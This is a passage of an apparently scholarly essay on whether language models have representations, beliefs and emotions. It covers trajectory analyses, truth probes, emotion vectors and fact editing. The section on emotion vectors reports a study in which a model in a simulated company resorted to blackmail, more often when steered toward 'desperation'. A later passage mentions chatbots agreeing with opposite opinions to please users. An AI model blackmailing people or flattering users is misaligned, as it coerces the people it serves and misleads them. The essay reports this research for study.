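Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength of the surviving change. If ten directions shared it equally, the effective rank would be 10. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but only 6.7 for all the layers together. So if we nudge the activation at the bottom in a random direction, nearly everything that reaches the top will lie along about seven directions.

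To check whether this narrowing comes from the design of transformers, the researchers used copies of OLMo that its developers had released from different stages of training. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 with its initial random weights and about 42 after training. The researchers also altered the matrices for Llama so that one direction no longer fed into another, while each layer kept its eigenvalues, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks certain directions. This raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Training therefore seems to produce much of the narrowing by making the directions feed into one another.

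This is a real discovery about language models, and we can state it without saying what any activation is about. It could also help researchers who intervene on activations, because it predicts which changes will fade before they reach the output and which will grow. Fernando and Guitchounts also treat the result as an upper limit on how many independent features can pass from input to output in one run, which seems too strong. Effective rank gives little weight to faint directions, but a faint direction may still determine which of two words the model produces. The calculation also covers only tiny changes to the activations for a given text.

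### Can the path reveal a wrong answer?

Other researchers have studied whether the shape of a path reveals what kind of work the model is doing. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, gave 150 short prompts to three small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that the path turned by an average of 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer for prompts that required several steps of reasoning, and by 0.27 to 0.31 for simple variations in wording. When a word such as "bank" appeared in one sentence about a river and another about savings, its two paths started close together and separated about a fifth of the way through the network. These figures need an independent check, because the caption to the graph of separating paths refers to "mock data". Pandey and colleagues also say that their findings are all correlations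 and don't show that the shape of a path affects what the model does.

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, set a harder test. They gave models questions from standard benchmarks together with possible answers, and tried to tell from the paths which answers were right. They began with simple measures, such as the length of each step, how quickly that length changes, and how sharply the path bends. The length of the steps worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but it didn't work consistently across benchmarks, and the measures were less reliable still in Qwen2.5-14B. So they trained a second network to read the complete series of steps,

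d(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)

Taking differences between layers was meant to remove whatever stays the same across them, such as which word the token is. A probe that reads a single layer can pick up on those details and then fail when the wording or topic changes.

But taking differences removes too much, because it discards where each step starts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that motion alone "under-determines the computation", since the meaning of a step can depend on its starting point. If a friend tells you only that they walked a mile north, you don't know whether they have reached the station. The paper also reports that the same statement ended up in different parts of the residual stream's space depending on whether the text before it supported or contradicted it.

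The researchers therefore gave their detector two further pieces of information: the region in which the answer's last token ended up, recorded as one of 128 codes, and the direction of the activation from the origin, without its length. They trained the detector on one benchmark of science questions and tested it on seven other benchmarks. With motion alone, it picked the right answer 63.2% of the time, about the same as a probe on a single layer (64.1%). Adding region and direction raised its accuracy to 75.2%. With other training benchmarks, the full detector beat motion alone by 7 to 12 percentage points. Region by itself was sometimes very informative. In a test where the model had to choose between two endings for a story, the region code was enough to judge 88.2% of endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

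The steps don't lose the location, because a point's position is its starting place plus all the steps so far, and the starting place depends only on the token. A detector could in principle add up the steps to work out where the point is, but making the motion detector four times as wide didn't close the gap. The finding is that location helps when the detector receives it in a form it can use. Being in a usable form is also what separates Baker and colleagues' stricter sense of "representation" from the loosest one.

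The detector can only compare answers that someone supplies, and each new model needs its own detector. On one test that changed a single fact in a Wikipedia passage, it chose correctly 51.9% of the time, while choosing the version the model gave the higher probability was correct 57.9% of the time. The researchers also didn't change any activations, so they haven't shown that the model itself uses the regions.

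### What a path leaves unsaid

In one sense a dynamical description of a transformer is already complete. The weights determine every step, so anyone who has them can calculate the model's output exactly, without mentioning Texas or rabbits. But for Llama this description contains eight billion numbers, and using it means running the model. The governor's equation is illuminating because it is short and still predicts everything we want to know about the arms. For a language model, researchers have to choose a summary, and it matters what that summary leaves out.

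The summaries so far predict fairly general things, such as whether a small change will fade and whether an answer is probably right. None of them predicts that a model will answer "Sacramento" when researchers replace its features for Texas with features for California. Predicting that requires knowing that one direction goes with Texas and another with California. A dynamicist could instead record that direction 1 leads to "Austin" and direction 2 to "Sacramento", but that list wouldn't help predict the model's answer to a new question, such as which ocean the state borders.

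The researchers used an answer key to find which regions of activation space contain right answers. They can say that right answers tend to end up in a region without claiming that the region *stands for* being right, and in that respect the dynamical approach does manage without representations. Egan would call the answer key an experimental variable. But the key depends on what the questions are about, so the description still refers to the world through the researchers' labels. And if someone moved an activation into the region for right answers, and the model then accepted a false statement and acted on it in later replies, it would be natural to ask whether the region had represented the statement as true.

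### A text that stays put

Van Gelder's deepest argument was that the engine and the governor's arms shape each other continuously. While a language model processes a prompt, its activations depend on the text but don't change it. An activation that tracks whether "keys" is plural, for example, can't make the word singular. So even if mutual influence did rule out representation in the governor, it would give us no reason to rule it out in the language model.

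Feedback does begin when the model writes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of path. A vertical path follows one token up through the layers, each of which has its own weights. A horizontal path stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model generates text. The same network runs at each step of a horizontal path, and each token it produces becomes part of its next input. This is closer to a governor with its engine, and "attractor" fits better here. A model stuck repeating a phrase, for instance, has plausibly fallen into one. But most of the experiments on paths follow vertical ones, where there is no feedback from the output.

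Even when it is writing, a model is less closely connected to its surroundings than the governor is. It acts in separate steps, and it can add to the text but can't change what is already there. The connection becomes closer when a person replies, or when the model controls a robot whose movements change what its camera records next. Wheeler thinks the strongest reasons for the dynamical approach come from agents like this robot, which act in a changing world. A description of the model alone might well leave out much of the explanation of such a robot's behavior.

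Language also makes unusual demands, because so much of it is about things that aren't there. Bechtel mentions an argument by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio that activities such as long-range planning need representations, since the things planned for are absent. The governor's engine, by contrast, is always present. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model can't interact with Texas or Austin, and the prompt names neither. Whatever leads to "Austin" has to come from the model's own weights and activations.

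A dynamicist has a better reply in the case of Anna's keys. The sentence that puts them in the drawer remains in the prompt, and the model can attend to it again whenever a question comes up, so it may not need to carry the location forward. It could use the text as a person uses a shopping list. Researchers could test this by letting the model read the whole story, then blocking attention to that sentence's tokens before asking where the keys are. If the model still answers correctly, later activations must have been carrying the location. If it can't, the model was relying on the sentence itself, and there may be no separate stand-in for the keys.

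## Can descriptions of function or of language use do without representations?

Dynamical descriptions replace talk of representations with equations and paths. Other critics propose plainer replacements, saying that a language model predicts the next token, that its inner states have certain causes and effects, that it transforms vectors, or that it supplies text for people to use. All these descriptions can be true of the same model, so we need to know what each one explains.

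David Marr, whose theory of vision Egan uses as an example, distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The first is the task, or what problem the system solves. The second is the algorithm, or how the system solves the problem, including which representations and procedures it uses. The third is the hardware, or which physical parts carry out the procedures. A calculator's task might be multiplication, its algorithm repeated addition, and its hardware a set of circuits. Someone who knows only that the calculator multiplies can't tell whether it adds repeatedly or looks up the answers in a table.

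In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies Marr's levels to language models and argues that we understand the algorithmic level least. Representational explanations belong at that level because Marr's definition of an algorithm includes representations. That definition doesn't prove that networks have representations, but it does mean that a description of the task or the hardware can't replace a representational explanation. A replacement would have to explain how the model performs the task.

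### "It only predicts the next token"

The most popular replacement describes a model as a next-token predictor, after the goal of its first stage of training. Kelly grants that this description explains a good deal. It leads us to expect that models will sometimes produce a common continuation rather than an accurate one, and that they will do worse on unusual versions of familiar tasks.

People who conclude that a model can't reason because it only predicts tokens are mistaking a training goal for a full account of the trained system. This is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. These people also tend to forget about later training, but a critic who said that a model "only predicts tokens and pleases raters" would still be describing only what training rewarded. Kelly compares this to describing a river as just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't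 explain why the river carved the valley it did.

Induction heads are an example of what the description leaves out. They are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Juana Ortiz" and "Juana" comes up again, they make "Ortiz" more likely to come next. Kelly cites a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. The goal of training was the same before and after, so it can't explain the change.

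Researchers can often trace an ability back to the training data. Millière and Buckner point out that it is unsurprising if a model suggests plausible chess moves after training on thousands of games. The training data explains why the model acquired this ability, but not how it chooses a move. In 2026 models proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. "It predicts the next token" can't explain how they did it, because that was also true of earlier models that failed at long division.

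A better sceptical argument is that models succeed only on cases close to their training data. Millière and Buckner take this seriously because a model's performance can collapse after a trivial change to a task. But this is a claim about how the trained model works, so nobody can establish it by pointing to the goal of training. Researchers can test it against particular representational explanations, such as the claim that a model tracks the grammatical subject of a sentence.

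### What "functional" leaves in

Functionalists hold that a state's causes and effects make it the kind of mental state it is. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury produces and that makes people wince and protect the injured part. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces functionalism proper to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967, and distinguishes it from a "shallow" kind of description that mentions only inputs and outputs. A shallow description cannot distinguish Blockhead, with its table of all possible conversations, from a person who talks the same way. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) similarly objects that such descriptions hide a system's internal mechanisms. A description of causes and effects therefore has to include inner states to compete with a representational one.

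A functional description of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might be that the word "Dallas" activates them and that, if the prompt also calls for a capital, they make "Austin" more likely. This description doesn't include the claim that the features stand for Texas.

Researchers have recently begun to call some inner states of language models "functional", which sounds like a description of this kind. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the best-known example. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed some patterns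 that also occurred in neutral text.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to give 64 activities chess-style ratings. Formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe another result from the same study. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. With more of the "desperate" vector and less of the "calm" vector, it did so 72% of the time, and with the opposite change it never did.

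Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", and that this doesn't imply that it feels anything. But they define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that come about through "underlying abstract representations of emotion concepts", so the definition still includes a claim about what the model represents.

Research on introspection uses "representation" in the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that a model's description of its own inner state be accurate, and that the model recognise the state before putting it into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts these criteria. Its experiments alter a model's hidden activations but not the visible text, to test whether the model's reports change too. It favours a "functional metacognitive interpretation" of the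 results, but still requires that a report come from a representation of the inner state and that it be accurate, which is possible only if the report has content.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to leaving content out. It uses effects on behaviour to identify states that resemble welfare, whatever their moral status, and asks whether such a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. One example is a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model, such as repeated rejection of its work. Yet the phrase "harm aimed at the model" groups very different texts by what they are about. *The Pain Axis* (2026) also notes that on some theories, pain represents damage to the body or commands its owner to protect the damaged part. If one of those theories is right, a state must have content to play the role of pain.

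Researchers can describe what causes a model's internal states without mentioning content, but they can't use such a description to identify the model's mistakes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message in which someone reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied the dose between safe and dangerous amounts. The activity of the emotion vectors changed with the dose, although nearly all the words stayed the same. A description without content would record how the activity depends on the number before "mg", and would need separate entries for burglars and every other threat. All these entries involve texts that describe something dangerous. We can list "texts about danger" as the cause without saying that the state represents danger, and Egan would presumably be satisfied with that. But if a user reports a lethal dose and the state stays inactive, we can only record that this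 text doesn't produce it. To say that the model *missed* the danger is to say that the state should have been active, and that is already a claim about what the state is for.

Goldenberg and Gross make the opposite complaint about functional emotions. They accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but doubt that these representations *function* as emotions. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they prepare to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the fear. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors merely affect which words come next, as any other information about the context would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. This fits the findings of Sofroniew and colleagues, whose vectors respond in much the same way to anyone's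 emotions. To distinguish a desperate chatbot from one processing a story about a desperate man, we have to say whose desperation the state represents. So it seems harder to describe these states without saying what they represent than without calling them emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross go too far, though, when they say that there is no sustained shift in how the model weights incoming information. A transformer's attention depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could change which words the model attends to. Researchers could check this by adding the "afraid" vector and measuring whether later tokens draw more information from words about threats.

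### Vectors called concepts

The way a text can change how a model processes it is also central to a proposal by the philosophers Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*. They describe a transformer as a system that "transforms concepts by means of concepts". The concepts it transforms are the vectors for tokens. The concepts that do the transforming are operations on those vectors, such as multiplication by a matrix. If *u* is a vector with *q* entries, and *M* is a matrix with rows *r*₁ to *r*_q, the new vector is

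L[M](u) = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + u_q r_q

Suppose *u* is (3, 1) and the rows are (1, 2) and (4, 0). The result is three times the first row plus the second, which is (7, 6). On Giunti and Garavaglia's interpretation, each entry of *u* gives the value of some property of the token, and the corresponding row describes what that property contributes to the new vector.

Training fixes some of a model's matrices, and the model computes others from its input. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model computes numbers from "class" and uses them as weights in an operation on the vector for "it". Giunti and Garavaglia call such operations dynamic. They are a good reason to think that a model does more than apply statistics it stored during training. Giunti and Garavaglia also describe two ways of organising attention so that no token receives information from later ones. One masks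 the later tokens and the other uses no mask, but both give the same outputs for the same inputs, so in Marr's terms they are two algorithms for the same task.

Giunti and Garavaglia suggest that dynamic weights could explain why prompts affect a model's behaviour so much. In a Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 72.8% of the time when a 187-word prompt gave it a personality and a writing style, but only 35.5% of the time when a 21-word prompt just told it to convince them. The number of dynamic weights grows in proportion to the prompt's length, but a recipe of the same length would produce just as many, and we wouldn't expect it to help. The number of weights therefore can't explain the difference without some account of what the weights do. Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation.

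*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) uses the word "concept" to indicate a functional role, and does not require that people be able to interpret the features involved. But it still treats the numbers in a vector as the values of a token's properties. A statement about how much of a property something has can be right or wrong, so this account still relies on representational content. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) makes this explicit in a system where vectors refer to objects and positions in a vector correspond to properties. Giunti and Garavaglia leave it to other theories to explain what makes a vector refer to one thing and not another.

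Without this interpretation, "transforms concepts by means of concepts" means only that a transformer changes vectors by means of matrices and other vectors, which is just as true of a transformer with random weights. It is also doubtful that each position in a vector has its own property. We could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream and adjust the weights to keep the model's outputs the same. Each position would then contain a mixture of the old numbers and presumably correspond to a different property. The account of dynamic weights is useful as a description of the algorithm, but it doesn't need the word "concept", and if we keep the word, the account doesn't replace representations.

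### Who keeps the score?

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein explain meaning by what people do with language. Suppose Ben tells Anna that her keys are in the drawer. In Robert Brandom's terms, Ben has made a commitment. Anna can conclude that the keys aren't in her coat, ask how Ben knows, and complain if the drawer is empty. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments somewhat as players keep score in a game. On this view, called inferentialism, Ben's sentence is about the keys because of what people may infer from it, not because of an inner state that already stood for the keys.

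Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies these ideas to chatbots. If a chatbot tells Anna where her keys are, only Anna keeps score: she decides whether the answer is acceptable, and people are responsible for what follows if she relies on it. A so-called hallucination is then a fluent claim without entitlement, not a failure of the machine's reasoning. Fenoglio thinks that neither greater capability nor evidence of introspection would change this, because making a commitment means being in a position where others can hold you to it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

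This account may identify who should answer for a mistake, but it doesn't explain why the model made it. When researchers replace Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changes while everyone's commitments stay the same. Fenoglio accepts that inner states can cause a model's reports about itself, so the account doesn't compete with explanations of how those states work. It is more relevant to Marr's level of the task, because people's practices help determine what counts as a right answer. That could help a theory of representation, which needs a standard of error for cases like the Kraków one.

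Other philosophers look for inferential connections inside the model. On conceptual role semantics, which Millière and Buckner discuss, a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can learn these connections from text. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. If they are right, a state's role among other states supplies its content rather than replacing it. Ned Block, who developed the theory, questioned whether such a role *is* content or only helps to determine it. His version also required roles that connect the senses with action, and a model that only processes text has no obvious equivalent. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that conceptual roles alone could give a model's words meaning. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025)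 distinguishes inferential from referential meaning, which allows that a model could have one without the other.

People who explain meaning through use also disagree about how much of that use a text preserves. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which models can capture. Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, follow the linguist Roy Harris, who held that signs have no fixed meanings and that people make meaning afresh as they work out what to do next. In their view, a model's training text is an archive of past acts of communication, and its statistics can't account for even the simplest new act, such as saying "boo" to a goose.

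### Tablets that predict themselves

Bishop and Cowley are partly responding to a bolder claim by the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. Barenholtz imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and somebody writes a program that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. Even with that program, we would still want to know what the symbols meant. Barenholtz compares the tablets to the internet and the program to a language model, which gives each word an address in a many-dimensional space based only on the word's relations to other words. "There is no content at the address," Barenholtz writes, yet the model learns to produce language. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, Barenholtz concludes that language "just continues itself" and doesn't need a model of the world. Crooked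 Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) reports a similar claim by the scholar Leif Weatherby, that text doesn't have to refer to the physical world.

Barenholtz is right that text contains enough structure for a machine to continue it. But that fact about the task doesn't establish the claim about the algorithm, which is that nothing inside the machine stands for anything. Suppose the tablets are a merchant's accounts, with quantities on the left and totals on the right. A program might predict the totals on new tablets by adding. If we found an adder inside the program, we would have good reason to say that some of its states represented numbers, even if nobody had told the programmer what the marks meant.

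Othello-GPT is a real case of this kind, since it has states that track the squares of a board that does not appear in its transcripts. Also, Barenholtz's "address" is only the vector a token starts with. Later layers change that vector to suit the context, so even if the initial vector had no content, later ones might.

Recent evidence supports Barenholtz on a narrower point. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and do no further processing. Probes on these vectors could predict where places are and when historical figures died, and could classify twelve emotions in stories that never named them. Language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a lot. But where the paper could examine this advantage in detail, it came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. An internal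 map or timeline should also help order places *within* a country and people within a century. So when a probe can predict locations or emotions from a model's activations, it may be detecting little more than which words tend to occur together.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps to explain why this works. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, so a system that learns only which words occur together will arrange the names roughly as on a map. The same goes for dates, while words for repeating times, such as the months, form a circle. This plausibly explains where the maps come from, but it doesn't show that the model never uses them as maps, and the paper itself holds that models exploit this geometry in their computations. Barenholtz compares transformers to jello, which takes the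 shape of its mould. Here the mould is the statistics of text, which carry information about geography because people often mention neighbouring towns together on account of their being neighbours.

These findings weaken the evidence from probes more than the evidence from interventions. A static embedding can place "Dallas" near "Texas", but it has no later steps in which replacing Texas with California could change an answer to "Sacramento". Barenholtz could reply that those steps also use relations between words. They may, but that bears on what the model's inner states are about, and we would still need to mention those states to explain its answers.

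Barenholtz extends the argument to people, saying that if language can continue itself, that is presumably how it works in us too. But a machine's ability to continue text from its statistics doesn't show that people talk that way, just as one calculator's use of a table doesn't show that another calculator uses one. Barenholtz also allows that other systems in the brain can prompt language. When Barenholtz sees the podcast's host and says "there's Michael Levin", vision supplies the information and language carries on from there. Something in the language system must then vary with who is in view and affect which name comes out. If it were in the wrong state, Barenholtz would call Levin by another person's name. This is close to what Harding requires of a representation, although Barenholtz says the language system can do without representations.

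## Do belief, desire and understanding apply to language models?

A model could contain many states that represent things and still not believe anything. Suppose Henry believes that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Some state of his brain presumably represents the keys as being there, but believing it involves much more. He will go to the kitchen when he wants to drive, and he will give the same answer however people ask where the keys are. Henry himself also has the belief, not a part of his brain. So to find out whether a language model has beliefs, we need to know how its inner states work together and whether there is a single thing that could have the beliefs.

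### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Henry comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990), which argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no such things as beliefs, even in people. The paper took no position on whether human memory does work that way.

Ramsey and colleagues start from the ordinary assumption that each belief is a separate item and can act by itself, which they call propositional modularity. In one example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten where the keys are and nothing else, which suggests that beliefs are separate items. In another, Inspector Clouseau questions a butler who claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs.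 Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one he used.

They then trained a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They used sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws", each coded as a pattern across the input units. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training data.

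No part of Network A stores "Dogs have fur" by itself. Each sentence depends on many weights, and each of those weights helps with many other sentences. So it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one sentence played a part in its output for another. With Clouseau, we wanted to know exactly this kind of thing, namely whether a particular belief played a part in his conclusion.

Network B had the same design as Network A and learned the same sentences plus one more. A memory with separate entries would have gained one entry and kept the rest unchanged, but the weights of the two networks differed throughout. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, yet Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing in their units and weights that all networks storing it would share. Everyday psychology generalises about people who believe that dogs have fur. If people's memories were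 like these networks, those people would have no internal feature in common.

Still, beliefs may exist even if our theory of them is wrong. Astronomers rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets without concluding that planets didn't exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, didn't exist, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would be rejected in the same way if these networks were right, but they admitted that such decisions are a judgment call.

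Critics objected that the networks were toys, but the claim was conditional, so the objection doesn't affect it. A better reply is that the separate items are patterns of activity in the hidden units, since each sentence produces its own pattern. But the pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas Henry believes that dogs have fur even when he is asleep. Other philosophers deny that everyday talk of belief includes any theory of how brains store information. We say that Clouseau believes the hotel is closed because of what he says and does, and we would probably go on saying it whatever neuroscientists discovered. That seems right about most ordinary uses of the word, but it is less convincing when we ask which of two beliefs someone acted on, as a jury might.

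A network may also have something that works as a separate belief, even though its weights look like a jumble. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues could reasonably say that nobody had found such a thing. Researchers have since tried to change single facts in much larger networks.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right city, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. The activations that mattered most were in the middle layers, in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. They then changed some weights there so that the model would answer that the tower is in Rome. The edited model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the question, and most unrelated answers stayed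 the same.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, treats this as preliminary evidence of *tacit knowledge*, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. It lies between having a rule written down in a database and merely behaving as if one followed it. Behaviour alone can't identify the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be using pointed ears or slit pupils, and would get the same results. Davies therefore required three things:

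- the system's inputs and outputs have meanings;
- a single inner cause is responsible for all the answers that depend on the same fact;
- inputs about the same thing share a property that brings this cause into play.

Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet the last requirement, because the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes this requirement so that the patterns need only be close together. Meng's experiment tests the requirement of a single inner cause. If the model had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, changing one answer would not have changed the others.

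This result counts against extending the 1990 argument to language models, since one fact can change while most others stay the same. But it doesn't show that the model has a separate item for each fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layers Meng's method had identified, so researchers can evidently insert a new fact without finding where the old one was. We also need to know whether the edit carries over to uses of the fact beyond paraphrases. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would look for it on a map of Rome and leave it out of plans for a weekend in Paris.

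Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. It seems not to be, because we can know only what is true, and the edited model meets Davies's requirements for tacitly knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome about as well as the original model met them for Paris. "Tacit information" would be a safer name.

Critics of the 1990 networks pointed out that we can simply tell Henry where his keys are, whereas a network would need retraining. A user can now simply tell a language model too, by putting the fact in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this to answer an argument they draw from the philosopher Grace Helton, that believers must be able to change their minds in response to evidence. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations change with what they tell it. It might therefore have beliefs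 that last for a conversation, even if evidence can't change what its weights store.

### Beliefs read off behaviour

According to interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its complex behaviour, so we don't need to examine its internal workings. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. We have to attribute beliefs and desires together. For example, if Henry opens the refrigerator, we can infer that he thinks the keys are there only if we assume that he wants them.

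Interpretationism holds that a system must act to have beliefs and desires, but a plain language model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer after it had played the responder. This might show that it took account of the other player's position, or only that earlier text influences later text.

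Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide stronger evidence of belief and desire. They break a job into parts, write a plan, test the results and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the fault is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models have representations, but they still think it is an open question whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and by default it starts each session without memory of the last. Its behaviour also depends on several layers of training and instructions, which may conflict.

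They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in wording can change a model's answer or its whole manner, which makes it hard to find a goal that all its behaviour serves. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a new agent. An agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote in a different conversation. This reply deals with differences between conversations, but it doesn't help if the model contradicts itself when a user rephrases a question in the same conversation.

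Another reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation in a model's answers, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. That would explain why a chatbot agrees with opposite opinions from different people. But almost any answer could count as an attempt to please. To test the idea, researchers could reword questions without hinting at what the user would like to hear. If the answers still varied, the wish to please wouldn't explain that variation.

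Cappelen and Dever (2025) take a much bolder position in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing from everyday observations that ChatGPT has a whole mind. One such observation is that it understood a question about the capital of France and answered it. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, we are generally reliable at recognising when somebody answers a question, so we have good reason to trust our judgement that ChatGPT did. Answering a question requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to reply, and these require further beliefs and desires.

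If answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, and tests show that ChatGPT lacks them, we should conclude that it only produced the words an answer would contain. Cappelen and Dever's starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions, gives us a reason to look for the rest of the mind but doesn't guarantee that we'll find it.

Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive when they argue that a model's poor performance doesn't show that it has no mind. Children make things up and burst into tears because of what an imaginary friend said, and nobody doubts that they have minds. However, critics who call models unstable are also complaining that a model's answers often don't fit together. When a child insists that an imaginary friend hid the keys, the child's answers, tears and searches tend to fit together.

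### What a belief detector would have to find

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an inner representation with the right role in guiding thought and action. To find beliefs, they need to look inside the system, which is far easier with language models than with people. David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes" in these models. Like belief and desire, these would relate a system to a proposition, but they would not have all the features of the human versions. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of a model's attitudes, which might record that it treats "the bridge is closed" as true and has "the user gets home by six" as a goal. A list of active features would not be enough, because the log has to identify the attitude as well as the proposition.

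Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out in 2024 for an inner state to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires the state to track the truth, though it can sometimes be wrong. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent, so that a model which treats a sentence as true treats its negation as false. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects such as geography and chemistry. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output.

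These conditions are stricter than those Harding proposed for representations. A state could represent whether a noun is singular or plural without representing any sentence as true or false. Believing something involves taking it to be true, so somebody who believes that Paris is in France can't also believe that it isn't without some confusion.

Researchers had already tried to find such a state by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data, but they did worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Millière and Buckner report the suggestion that the probes had learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. The probes would then classify "Paris is not the capital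 of France" as true because it resembles a true sentence.

Later in 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered a more hopeful explanation. They found that, apart from an average that depends on the topic, a model's activation for a statement is roughly

τ**g** + τp**s**

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** marks truth in the same way for both kinds of sentence. The direction **s** marks it in opposite ways. In plain statements p is always 1, so a simple probe trained only on those will look along **g** + **s**. For a negated statement its score is then

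τ(**g** + **s**)·(**g** − **s**) = τ(|**g**|² − |**s**|²)

If **s** is longer than **g**, the score has the wrong sign and the probe classifies true negations as false and false ones as true, which is how it can do worse than guessing. A classifier that used both directions was about 94% accurate, so the failure of the early probes doesn't show that models lack a general marker of truth.

Uniformity is still a problem. The detector that uses the region and direction of a model's path outperformed a single-layer probe on new benchmarks, but it does not work everywhere.

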